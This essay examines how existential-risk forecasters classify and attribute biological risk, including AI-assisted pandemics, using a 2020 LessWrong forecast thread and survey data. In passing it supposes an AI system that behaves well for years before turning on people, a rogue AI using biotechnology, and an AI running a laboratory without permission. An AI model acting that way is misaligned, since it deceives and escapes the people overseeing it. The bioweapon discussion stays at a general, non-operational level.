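# Advanced biotechnology in existential-risk forecasts: conventional risk or future-technology risk

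## The disagreement and the terms it turns on

Existential-risk forecasters try to estimate the probability and timing of events that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They usually add up separate estimates for risks such as artificial intelligence, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and volcanoes. Many also sort these risks into two groups. Conventional risks already have some chance of happening each year, without further invention. Nuclear war is the standard example, since the weapons exist. Future-technology risks depend on a capability that nobody has yet, such as runaway nanotechnology.

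Advanced biotechnology, meaning biological capabilities that could produce agents more dangerous than those found in nature, doesn't fit neatly into either conventional risk or future-technology risk. Pandemics have occurred for thousands of years and laboratories already modify pathogens, but some of the capabilities that most worry forecasters may not exist yet. The classification matters a good deal to anyone who expects very powerful AI soon, because they may exclude future technologies from their list of risks on the ground that AI will arrive first. A forecaster did this publicly in September 2020, and a reader asked about it.

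### The exchange of September 2020

LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI, ran a thread that month in which people posted their probability of existential catastrophe. Each participant used Elicit, a tool from the research organisation Ought, to draw a curve over the years to 2120, and explained it in a comment. The organisers suggested that people state their definitions and say how they had divided the probability among scenarios.

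One participant expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as humans across most intellectual work, around 2030, give or take five years. The participant expected artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, within four years after that. Nearly all the risk in this forecast came from an ASI that people fail to control. The participant put the risk at 8% for the 2030s, 11% for the 2040s, 6% for the rest of the century, and 25.6% for the whole century. The estimate was higher for the 2040s than for the 2030s partly because a hostile ASI might need time to acquire the means to wipe out humanity, or might behave well for years before turning on people.

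The participant discussed other risks only briefly. They did not think any "conventional threat such as nuclear war, super pandemic or climate change" was likely to be existential, and thought supervolcanoes and asteroids very unlikely to be. They named biotechnology only once, saying that runaway nanotechnology or biotechnology would pose no very large risk after the 2050s because an ASI would by then firmly control civilisation.

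A commenter asked whether the conventional group included advanced biotechnology. If it did, the commenter found the label odd, because "conventional" suggests threats that people understand fairly well and have some experience of. The commenter granted that this is a spectrum and that people have limited experience of nuclear war and climate change too, but thought they have notably less experience of advanced biotechnology or advanced AI.

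The participant answered that advanced biotechnology was not a conventional risk, because they used the term for events that already had a background chance of happening as of about 2020, which excludes future technologies. They had left it out because they thought too little time remained before ASI for humans to develop it on their own. They expected an ASI to oversee its development and deployment, which would massively reduce the threat. If a rogue AI used biotechnology to kill people, the participant would attribute the catastrophe to the AI. The commenter said they understood "conventional" the same way and still found the omission odd, but acknowledged that short AI timelines at least explained it.

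Others in the thread made different choices about biology, mostly without comment. One took a personal AGI forecast, multiplied it by 50% for the chance that AGI goes badly, and added a small background rate for "everything else combined", including biology. Another assumed that risks from outside AI were unlikely to be existential and hardly affected the overall estimate. A third started from the forecasting website Metaculus and estimated biology separately, at 0.4% by 2100, compared with 6% for AI and 1% for nuclear war, but cautioned against taking the numbers too seriously. The organisers averaged the eight forecasts they had by late September and got 19.3% before 2120, with 2040 as the most dangerous year. Readers can't work out a figure for engineered pandemics from an average like that unless every contributor has said how they counted biology.

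### What the terms mean

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a global tyranny that never ends. The commenter who worked from Metaculus estimated only the chance that 100% of people die, and another pointed out that total existential risk should then be at least slightly higher. The gap between extinction risk and existential risk could be wide for AI, which might destroy humanity's potential without killing anybody, whereas a pandemic has to do its damage through illness, death and whatever breaks down as a result.

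A global catastrophe is an event that kills a stated share of humanity, such as 1% or 10%. At today's population, a 10% catastrophe would kill about 800 million people. That would be the worst event in recorded history, but humanity could still recover, so it need not be existential. How much the threshold matters depends on the risk. In a Metaculus series from 2019, forecasters gave AI a 9.7% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 and a 7.5% chance of killing more than 95%. The drop was much bigger for biological risks and nuclear war. Using the probability of a very bad pandemic as the probability of an existential catastrophe therefore overstates the existential risk from biology, perhaps by a lot.

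Forecasters also need a rule for dating a catastrophe. One participant in the thread used the date it becomes too late to prevent the outcome, rather than the date the last human dies. Under that rule, if people lose control of an ASI in 2034 and the deaths come in 2045, the catastrophe is dated to 2034.

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate h stays the same every year, the chance of at least one event in n years is

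1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

A constant hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 a year comes to about 9.5% over a century. Conversely, a 1 in 30 chance over a century corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 0.034% a year, or roughly 1 in 2,950. But the rate may rise as dangerous tools get cheaper or fall as vaccines and surveillance improve, so two forecasters who agree on the total for the century can still disagree sharply about the next ten years.

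AGI and ASI are harder to define. As a rough illustration, an AGI could do the work of a competent programmer, lawyer or research biologist, and an ASI would outperform the best human teams in all of those jobs. But forecasters do not agree on the threshold. In a companion LessWrong thread on the arrival of human-level AI, one person defined it as a single model that can see, talk, act and reason. Another meant an AI better at every task than any human alive in 2020, and a third counted from the first year of radical economic, technological or scientific progress. These events could happen years apart.

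An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a defined level of AI arrives, and a single year only summarises it. When the organisers of the companion thread combined the top-voted forecasts, the median date for human-level AI was June 2047, with roughly a 30% chance of arrival by 2036 and about a 20% chance of arrival after 2100 or never. The participant who left out biotechnology had a much shorter and narrower timeline, with stated ranges that, taken at face value, put ASI between 2025 and 2039. This difference matters for biological risk because someone who accepts the 2047 median expects more than a decade of extra time in which something could go wrong in a laboratory before even human-level AI arrives.

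### How much can hang on the word "pandemic"

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that the chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century is about 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. An engineered pandemic is one caused by a deliberately modified or designed pathogen, whether released on purpose or by accident. Ord offered the numbers as best guesses at the order of magnitude, to be revised as evidence comes in.

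One figure is about 333 times the other. A forecaster who uses "pandemic" to mean only the natural kind is talking about a hundredth of a percentage point, which no forecast of this sort can resolve, while one who includes engineered pathogens is talking about 3.3 percentage points. Those 3.3 points would be more than half of the 6% that the LessWrong participant allowed for the last stretch of the century, and about an eighth of the 25.6% total, though the periods do not match exactly because Ord's century runs to about 2120. Readers had no way to tell which meaning "super pandemic" had before the commenter asked.

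Engineered pandemics also make up a fifth of Ord's own estimate of total existential risk. He put the risk from all causes at 1 in 6 for the century, or about 17%. *Critical review of The Precipice*, an essay that disputes the book's central claim, notes that roughly ten of those percentage points come from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests. Engineered pandemics add another 3.3 points, so Ord's total without advanced biotechnology would be about 13%.

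None of this makes Ord's figure right. *Exaggerating the risks part 13*, from a sceptical series on such forecasts, reports that many leading effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) put existential risk from biological causes by 2100 between 1.0% and 3.3%. Its author thinks those estimates are a bit too high, and complains that it was hard to get effective altruists to say directly what the threat is supposed to be. The complaint is as much about definitions as about numbers, because it is difficult to argue that an estimate is too high when the event it refers to is unclear.

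The published estimates are fairly close together compared with the difference the label can make. Ord's 3.3% is about eight times the 0.4% in the LessWrong thread, and part of that gap comes from comparing extinction with the wider category of existential catastrophe. A sceptic could go far below 0.4%, but among people who gave a number, whether they meant natural or engineered pathogens could easily matter more than how worried they were.

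Collecting more estimates does not remove the difficulty. MichaelA (2020), in *Database of existential risk estimates*, had announced a shared, open spreadsheet of published figures that April. The participant had made the forecast before looking at it and promised after the exchange to read it. The database covers existential risk "or similarly extreme outcomes", which is sensible for a collection but means users have to check which outcome each row refers to. Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk*, wanted to take such numbers on trust, especially for synthetic biology, about which he said he knew barely anything, but he concluded that none of the aggregate forecasts looked reliable. The 2020 thread contained a small example of the problem, in two Metaculus forecasts that are hard to reconcile. Metaculus then showed a 2% chance of existential catastrophe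 by 2100, while its forecasters also gave AI alone about a 7% chance of killing more than 95% of humanity by the same date.

### Three questions inside one exchange

The commenter combined three questions in one short query: what "conventional" means, how large the risk from advanced biotechnology is, and whether the harm could occur before ASI arrives. The answers do not depend on one another in the way the reply suggests.

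The line between conventional and future-technology risks is a convention. Moving it changes nothing about any pathogen or laboratory, and different rules for drawing it can work. But it can make an estimate of total risk wrong if a risk that fits neither category is left out or one that fits both is counted twice.

Whether forecasters classify engineered pandemics as a conventional risk or a future-technology risk does not determine how large they think the risk is. A forecaster can call them conventional because they are already possible, and still think the chance of an existential one is tiny. Another can call them a future-technology risk and consider them the greatest danger of the century after AI.

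The risk exists before ASI only if the dangerous capability arrives first. The years between the two arrivals, if any, are the exposure period, when a biological catastrophe could happen with no superintelligence to prevent or cause it. A risk that is large over a century may be small over a short exposure period, so Ord's 1 in 30 and the participant's omission conflict less than they appear to.

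In the reply, the participant moved from "not conventional" to "needs future technology" to "comes after ASI" as though each implied the next. If some capability for engineering a pandemic existed in 2020, such a pandemic already had a background chance of happening, which makes the risk conventional by the participant's own definition. The argument from ASI cannot exclude that risk, because the exposure period had already begun. If the capability arrives in 2028, it is a future technology as of 2020, as the participant said, but it still comes before ASI on the participant's central dates. The argument excludes only capabilities that humans would not reach until after ASI, and the participant offered no evidence that all of advanced biotechnology belongs in that class.

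The reply also contained no probability for the years before ASI. Ord's 1 in 30, spread evenly over the century, comes to about a third of a percentage point per decade. That is much less than the 8% the participant assigned to the 2030s, but slightly more than the participant assigned to stranger possibilities such as the shutdown of a simulated universe, the collapse of the physical vacuum and a hostile alien superintelligence. Together, these stranger possibilities made up less than 1% of the forecast's total existential risk.

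## Choosing a rule for what counts as a conventional risk

In the 2020 exchange, the participant used a date to decide which risks were conventional, while the commenter used how much experience and understanding people have of a threat. Other writers sort risks by their cause, by whether they are current or emerging, or by how they build up over time. Each rule suits its author's purpose, but the rules classify biological risks differently. A forecaster who takes a definition from one author and a list of risks from another can leave out part of the biological risk without noticing.

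### Five rules and their purposes

The participant wanted to know what could go wrong before ASI, so it made sense to sort risks by date. Under this rule, a forecaster picks a date and asks whether the event could have happened that year with the technology that existed. The event need not have happened before. A full-scale nuclear war never has, but it has been possible for decades. The rule gives a clear answer in many cases, and forecasters who use it have to say which capabilities they think existed at the time. Its main drawback is that risks can change category over time. Someone who redoes a 2020 forecast in 2026 may have to reclassify a risk as conventional even if they think it is no more dangerous than they had expected.

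The commenter's rule has no cut-off, since people can have any amount of experience with a threat. It is most useful for deciding how far to trust an estimate. But people can have experience of a technique without any experience of the disaster it might cause. Laboratories have modified pathogens for decades, yet nobody has confirmed a pandemic caused by an engineered one. People also have long experience of natural pandemics, but not of one on the scale that matters in an existential-risk forecast. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of possible causes, cites estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 1–5% of the world's population. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of human extinction.

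Ord's *The Precipice* surveys everything that might end humanity's prospects and divides the risks into natural, human-made and future ones. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are natural risks, nuclear war and climate change are human-made, and AI is a future risk. Ord also covers pandemics in the chapter *Future risks*, although he begins his discussion of them with historical plagues such as the Black Death. The placement makes sense because nearly all the pandemic risk in his estimate comes from engineered pathogens. But someone who read only the contents page could easily think he regarded pandemics in general as a future danger.

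A scheme like this also needs a definition of "natural". An entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines a natural existential risk as one that arises from natural processes rather than from deliberate or accidental human activity. By that definition, an unaltered virus that escapes from a laboratory is not a natural risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh instead separates exogenous risks, which are broadly unrelated to human activity, from endogenous risks, which people cause or strongly influence. He counts even natural pandemics as endogenous, because their spread depends so much on how people interact with one another and with their environment.

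The division into current and emerging risks comes from reports for policymakers. Pamlin and Armstrong wrote *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015) for the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation to encourage action and wider use of risk-assessment methods. The report defines current risks as those that threaten humanity now because of its economic and technological development, and emerging risks as those that could end civilisation but could also help to reduce the current ones. The definition of emerging risks doesn't include a date, so a technology already in use could meet it.

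Pamlin and Armstrong classed a global pandemic as a current risk, along with nuclear war and extreme climate change. They classed synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological systems, as an emerging risk, along with AI and nanotechnology. They described synthetic biology as adding human intention to the traditional risk of a pandemic. Their entry on it covers biological warfare, bioterrorism and laboratory leaks of dangerous pathogens, and some of these risks are much older than synthetic biology.

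A year later, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), another report for the same foundation, made a similar split. According to IFLScience, it covered events capable of killing at least 10% of humanity and divided them into two groups, one of which was ongoing risks. Natural pandemics were in the ongoing group, while engineered pandemics were among the emerging risks. Yet the report's list of the most serious and likely threats over the next five years, as summarised in BioEdge's *Eve of Destruction?*, included an engineered pandemic as well as a natural one and nuclear war. A forecaster who took "emerging" to mean "not possible yet" would therefore have excluded a risk that the report listed as an immediate concern.

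The foundation did not keep this scheme. Its annual report for 2022 (Global Challenges Foundation, 2023) grouped biological warfare with chemical and nuclear warfare under weapons of mass destruction and gave pandemics a separate chapter. That arrangement is convenient for studying treaties and armies, but less so for adding up all the ways a pathogen could cause a catastrophe.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead wanted to know when humanity should hurry through a dangerous period and when it should wait. He distinguished state risks from step risks. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, he appears to have originated the distinction, although some mentions of it predate the book. A state risk accumulates for as long as humanity remains in a vulnerable condition. For example, a large asteroid impact is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because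 there is an extra year in which it could happen. A step risk is concentrated in a transition, such as the arrival of a new technology, and generally does not depend on how long the transition takes.

This gives humanity a reason to reduce state risks as soon as it can, but no general reason to speed up or delay a risky transition. McAleese later built a calculation on this distinction in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* The state/step distinction does not divide risks into conventional and future ones, since a state risk might have existed for millions of years or begin in 2040. But it matters for the participant's argument, because a short wait for ASI gives a state risk less time to accumulate and may not reduce a step risk.

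### The rules applied to six cases

The six cases in the table run from the oldest biological danger to one that does not exist yet, mirror-image bacteria. These would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules found in all known life. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that in 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating such bacteria because they feared widespread and lethal infection.

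The table uses 2020 as the date for the participant's rule. None of the other authors classified all six cases, so several entries apply their definitions to cases they did not discuss.

| Case | Background chance in 2020 | Experience and understanding | Ord's natural, human-made and future risks | Current or emerging | State or step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | Conventional | Long experience, but none at extinction scale | Natural by cause, placed under future risks | Current | State |
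| Laboratory escape of a natural pathogen | Conventional | Known escapes, but no confirmed global catastrophe | Human-made by cause, placed under future risks | Unclear: pandemics are current, laboratory leaks appear under emerging | State |
| State weapons programme using twentieth-century methods | Conventional | Some, much of it secret | Human-made by cause, placed under future risks | Emerging by heading, current by date | State |
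| Pathogen modified with present methods | Conventional if the methods could already cause such a catastrophe in 2020 | Experience of the methods, none of a confirmed pandemic | Future | Emerging | State, once people have the methods |
| Pathogen designed with AI help | Future technology | Very little | Future | Emerging | Step on arrival, then state |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Future technology | None | Future | Emerging | Step at first creation, then possibly state |

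The rules mostly agree about mirror-image bacteria, which nobody can make or has any experience of. They also come fairly close to agreeing about natural pandemics, apart from Ord's chapter heading. They differ more on the cases in between, particularly laboratory escapes and old-fashioned weapons programmes.

Laboratory escapes had happened before 2020, so they are not a future risk. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) describes a case from Ord's book in which a livestock virus escaped from a British research facility in 2007 through a badly maintained pipe. The facility repaired the pipe and got its licence renewed, but two weeks later there was another leak. This was a disaster for farmers, though nowhere near an existential catastrophe. State biological weapons programmes are older still, and Wiblin and colleagues also note that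 Japan had one in the Second World War and used it against China. Yet the 2015 list puts laboratory leaks and biological warfare under synthetic biology, an emerging risk.

The entry for pathogens designed with AI help is the most likely to change with the date. In 2020 such a pathogen was a future technology by any reasonable definition. Whether it still was in 2026 depends on what AI systems and laboratories could do by then, which is an empirical question.

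### Why the rules disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "biotechnology". It covers growing a natural pathogen in a laboratory, which people have done for well over a century, and building an organism from mirror-image molecules, which nobody has done. Whether biotechnology exists yet depends on which capability is meant.

The rule would also have to specify who could make the weapon. Governments have had major biological weapons programmes in the past. ÓhÉigeartaigh warns that progress in biology is reducing the money, expertise and equipment needed to develop dangerous agents, and that small groups may one day be able to cause a global catastrophe. A date for "engineered pandemics" that leaves out the actor could therefore be right for a national laboratory but decades too early for a small group. The difference matters because a government may want a weapon it can control,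 while a cult might want to kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to wipe out humanity except for its own few thousand members. It carried out local attacks with a nerve agent, and tried and failed to make an effective biological weapon.

Forecasters can also agree about what technology existed but disagree about whether it could cause the event being forecast. The participant was forecasting an existential catastrophe, so someone could accept that laboratories were modifying pathogens in 2020 and still say that none of those pathogens could have ended civilisation. On that view, an engineered pandemic was already possible in 2020, but an existential one still needed future technology.

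This is the best defence of the participant's classification, and Ord partly supports it. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he did not think scientists who make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it were creating much of the existential risk. Even if such a pathogen escaped, he said, it would be only somewhat worse than its wild relatives and would still be very unlikely to kill everyone. But he was much more alarmed by programmes that try to produce weapons, which states have run for a long time. To use this defence, the participant would have needed to argue that no weapons programme in 2020 could have caused an existential catastrophe. That may be true, but it is a claim about what those programmes were capable of, and it doesn't follow from calling biotechnology a future technology.

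A single technology, such as nuclear weapons, can also bring a step risk when it arrives and a state risk afterwards. The physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end human life. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American project to build the bomb, had others check the calculation, and they concluded that Teller was wrong, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's report. If Teller had been right, the danger would have been a step risk, because the first explosion could have killed everyone. Nuclear war is a state risk, because the danger came later and has lasted as long as the arsenals have.

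Biology could follow the same pattern. The first laboratory to make mirror-image bacteria might release them by accident before anyone knew how to contain them, which would be a step risk. If the method then spread, humanity would face a chance of another release each year until it had adequate defences, which would be a state risk. The EA Forum's entry associates state risks mainly with nature and step risks mainly with human activity, and concludes that most existential risk comes from moving into new states. Nuclear arsenals and biological weapons programmes count against that conclusion, because people created both and both remain dangerous for as long as they exist.

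This matters to someone who expects ASI soon. Suppose a biological state risk has a hazard rate of 0.03% a year. The chance of catastrophe is then about 0.3% over 10 years and about 0.9% over 30, so ASI arriving in 10 years instead of 30 would avoid most of the risk. Now suppose a new technology carries a one-off risk of 1% when people first use it. If they first use it five years from now, the risk is 1% whether ASI arrives in 10 years or 30, because ASI could change that risk only by arriving before the technology.

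### Whether labels matter if the total is right

A correct total is the same whichever category engineered pandemics are in, so a forecaster might object that sorting risks is a waste of time. Someone who estimates the risk from all biological causes together, and says so, can indeed ignore the categories.

However, forecasters often sort the risks before they have any numbers, and then choose a method for each group. Ord's estimates for natural and engineered pandemics show how much the choice of method matters. Wiblin and colleagues asked him why the two were so far apart. For natural risks, he relied mainly on humanity's survival for about 2,000 centuries, which would be very unlikely if the natural risk per century were large. For engineered pandemics, which have no such record, he relied on the fact that somebody might be trying to kill as many people as possible, whereas evolution favours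 pathogens that spread, and favours killing the host only to the extent that it helps them spread.

If a forecaster classes engineered pandemics as conventional and estimates all conventional risks from humanity's record of survival, they would put the risk from an engineered pandemic at about 1 in 10,000 instead of Ord's 1 in 30. The classification alone would lower the estimate, even though nobody had given a reason to think Ord's figure was too high.

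The same mistake is possible on a smaller scale with natural pandemics. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long humans and their close relatives have survived, that exogenous risks have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing extinction in any year. That is less than about 1 in 8,700 over a century, which is close to Ord's figure. But ÓhÉigeartaigh classes pandemics as endogenous, so anyone who applies the limit to them has to justify doing so. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the survival argument does not quite fit pandemics, because modern life has made people safer in some ways and more vulnerable in others. He thought these changes left the risk roughly the same, but found it hard to be sure.

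Labels also affect what people leave out or count twice. The headings in the foundation's 2022 report, used as a checklist, cover a deliberate attack by an army and a natural outbreak, but they don't make clear where to put an engineered pathogen that escaped from a civilian laboratory. Someone who assumed that "pandemics" meant natural ones might leave it out, and someone who added an estimate for biological warfare to one for all pandemics might count the same attack twice. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) is a clearer starting point because its examples of existential risks list engineered pandemics separately, alongside nuclear war.

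A defender of the objection could fairly reply that these mistakes come from carelessness, and that a careful forecaster would choose the right method and check for gaps under any labels. But to do those checks, the forecaster has to know which pathogens, methods and years each estimate covers, and working that out is most of the work of making a more detailed classification.

### One group or several

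In practice, a forecaster can either put all of advanced biotechnology in one group or split it by capability and date. An invented example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 expects ASI in 2035 and considers three biological capabilities. The first already exists and carries a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe each year. The second will arrive in 2028 and carry a 0.03% chance each year from then on. The third will arrive in 2040 and carry a 0.02% chance each year. For simplicity, the example leaves out any step risk.

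If the forecaster calls the whole field a future technology and excludes it, the biological risk before ASI is zero. If the forecaster calls it all conventional and applies all three hazard rates from 2020 onward, the risk is about 0.9%. Splitting the field is the only option that uses the forecaster's beliefs about when each danger begins. Under the split, the existing capability contributes 0.15% over 15 years, the one that arrives in 2028 contributes 0.21% over seven years, and the one that arrives in 2040 contributes nothing, for a total of 0.36%.

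Classifying all biotechnology risk as future-technology risk is simple, and it would do little harm if the existing risk were negligible. But it excludes old weapons programmes and current laboratory work from the forecast of conventional risk, along with mirror-image bacteria.

Putting everything under conventional risk avoids that omission. But the forecaster then counts dangers during years when nobody could have caused them, and may use a constant hazard rate for a field in which the rate could rise sharply as new methods arrive. The word "conventional" also suggests more experience than anyone has, which was the commenter's original complaint. A reader who saw a single figure for biology under that label might reasonably assume the forecaster had based it on past pandemics.

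Splitting the field takes more work and relies on some weak evidence. The forecaster needs a date and a hazard rate for each capability, and specialists may disagree about both. A long list of small numbers can look more precise than it is, and people sometimes give a higher total when they estimate many parts separately than when they estimate the whole. The parts can also overlap. If a state used AI to improve a weapon it had first developed with older methods, the forecaster would need to avoid counting the resulting pandemic twice. The list also needs regular updates, because a future capability in one edition may exist by the next.

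Because of these drawbacks, the number of groups should be small. For a forecast about the years before ASI, three are probably enough: capabilities that exist at the stated date, those that people are likely to develop before ASI, and those that they are likely to develop only afterwards. The forecaster can give a range of dates where the evidence is poor, and can add a step risk if a new capability would be especially dangerous on its first use. The forecaster still has to decide which capabilities will arrive only after ASI, but readers can see that decision and disagree with it.

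## Deciding when an AI-assisted pandemic counts as an AI risk

Weaker AI may help people develop some dangerous biological capabilities before ASI exists. A pandemic could then have a human attacker, an engineered pathogen and a language model among its causes. A forecaster who estimates AI and biological risks separately has to decide which category it belongs in. The 2020 participant would count a catastrophe as an AI risk if a rogue AI used biotechnology to kill people. This rule doesn't cover a person who uses a language model to plan an attack.

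An attribution rule assigns a catastrophe with several causes to one category of risk. Forecasters can base this rule on what physically killed people, on whether the catastrophe would have happened without AI, or on who chose to cause the harm. Each rule is reasonable, but forecasters who mix them can count the same pandemic twice or leave it out.

### Three attribution rules

Under the mechanism rule, a pandemic is a biological risk because a pathogen caused the deaths, whoever made it. One example is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence*, which runs until 2030. RAND is an American research organisation that works on national security. The answer depends on whether reputable sources find it highly likely that human bioengineering caused the event. Scientists could look for signs of engineering in the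 pathogen's genetic sequence, but they could not tell from it whether the engineer had consulted a language model. The mechanism rule therefore needs less evidence than the others. It also suits people who plan vaccines and surveillance, since those defences are useful whoever made the pathogen.

The necessary-cause rule counts a pandemic as an AI risk if it would not have happened without AI. This suits a company deciding whether to release a model, because the company wants to know what difference the model would make. But most events have several necessary causes. An attack that could not have happened without AI also could not have happened without a pathogen, so the rule puts the attack in a single category only if the forecaster decides in advance that AI takes priority. The forecaster also has to guess what would have happened without AI, since an attacker who succeeded with a chatbot's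 help in 2028 might have succeeded alone in 2031.

Under the choice rule, the forecaster asks whether a human or an AI system chose to cause the harm. *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* separates "misuse risks", which result from human decisions, from "accident risks", such as a takeover by a misaligned AI. Some prediction markets draw a similar line. For example, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, which concerns a million deaths, excludes deaths from human decisions in which AI is merely a tool.

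The choice rule is harder to apply when a human sets the goal and leaves most of the work to an AI. In another market, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a disaster counts if a human tells an AI to cause it and leaves the planning to the AI, but not if the AI serves only as a research assistant. The market's creator said that a case in between would resolve as neither yes nor no. That is acceptable for a small bet, but someone forecasting total existential risk has to assign the probability of such cases to some category.

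### The rules applied to four cases

| Case | Mechanism rule | Necessary-cause rule | Choice rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacker helped by AI | Biology | AI if the attack would have failed or never begun without it, otherwise biology | Human misuse |
| AI system acting against its operators | Biology | AI, unless people would have caused the same catastrophe anyway | AI |
| Laboratory accident in AI-accelerated research | Biology | AI if the accident would not have happened without the acceleration, otherwise biology | Neither, because nobody chose the harm |
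| Attack in which AI played no part | Biology | Biology | Human misuse |

The rules differ most when a human carries out the attack. Suppose an experienced virologist uses a chatbot to save a week of reading while preparing an attack, and a novice uses one to do work that would otherwise have been impossible. Under the necessary-cause rule, the virologist's attack is a biological risk and the novice's is an AI risk. The choice rule classifies both as human misuse, and the forecaster then has to decide whether to list misuse under AI, under biology or separately.

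The laboratory accident shows that a forecaster can apply the necessary-cause rule to a rate even when nobody could apply it to a single event. If AI lets a laboratory run ten times as many experiments, and each is as risky as before, about nine in ten of the resulting accidents are due to the acceleration. Investigators could not identify which accidents those were, but a forecaster needs only the increase, which is the new accident rate minus the old one.

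The choice rule needs an extra clause for accidents. The clause could classify an accident by who decided to do the research. An accident in an ordinary laboratory would then be a human risk even if AI had designed the experiment, while an accident in a laboratory that an AI was running without permission would be an AI risk.

### The gap in the 2020 forecast

The participant's remark about rogue AI follows the choice rule. The rest of the forecast had no category for human misuse of AI weaker than ASI. Such an attack was not a conventional risk if it depended on technology that did not exist in 2020, and it was not a rogue-AI risk because a human chose the harm.

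AI weaker than ASI could also help people develop advanced biotechnology sooner, which makes it less safe to assume that ASI will arrive first. A forecaster who expects a few years between AGI and ASI, as the participant did, should expect biotechnology to advance faster in those years.

### What forecasters expect AI to add

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of how language models might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that language models had reached particular levels of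 ability by early 2026.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants did not expect AI to do this well until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched a group of top virologists by April 2025.

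The study's figure for safeguards comes from a different scenario, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that scenario at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% is therefore comparable with the 1.25%, not with the 1.5% from the virology test.

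These experts may not be typical of their field. *We don't know how concerned experts are*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that the institute invited about 1,500 experts and only 46 (3%) finished. The institute had told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. People willing to spend that long on a survey about biological risk could easily be more worried than their colleagues. That is a good reason not to treat 0.3% as the view of the profession, but the figure can still illustrate how double counting works.

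A later survey for the institute casts doubt on 1.5% as a current figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question about 2028 to 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. They also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, and included both accidental and deliberate releases. The median was again 0.3%, even though o3 had matched the virologists on the test months earlier. Because the panel was different, this does not show that anyone had changed their mind, but it suggests that o3's result was not enough to raise forecasts to 1.5%.

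The median among the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned that a laboratory trial had found no significant benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. When asked to imagine a future trial in which access to AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, forecasters gave a median of 0.7%. Forecasters disagreed widely in the first survey, where a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

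### Counting the increase twice, or not at all

Suppose a forecaster accepts the 2025 study's figures of 0.3% and 1.5%, treats the 1.2-point difference as the risk that AI adds, and assumes that all these epidemics would be deliberate attacks by people. The total risk is 1.5% a year, but the two columns may add up to a different figure, depending on the rule for what each one counts.

| Rule for the AI column | Rule for the biology column | AI | Biology | Sum |
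|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Mechanism | 0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Necessary cause | Necessary cause | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Choice, with human misuse under biology | Choice, with human misuse under biology | 0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Necessary cause | Mechanism | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Choice | Necessary cause | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Any rule gives the right total if the forecaster uses it throughout. The double count in the fourth row could happen if an AI specialist reports the risk that AI adds and a biosecurity specialist reports the risk from all human-caused epidemics. Adding their two figures together counts the 1.2 points twice and overstates the total by 80%.

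The omission in the last row could happen if the AI specialist counts only harm that an AI chose, as the 2020 participant did, and the biosecurity specialist counts only attacks that would have happened without AI. Neither estimate then includes the 1.2 points, so the forecaster understates the total by 80%, even if both specialists answered their own questions correctly. If the annual rates held for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 14% with the increase and 3% without it.

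The subtraction is approximate because the study's 0.3% is an overall forecast for 2028, which already includes whatever chance the experts gave to AI raising the risk. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is also far from an existential catastrophe, and even the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, the death of 10% of humanity, is about 8,000 times higher. The example shows how to add the columns, but copying its 1.2 points into an existential-risk forecast would be a much bigger mistake than counting them twice.

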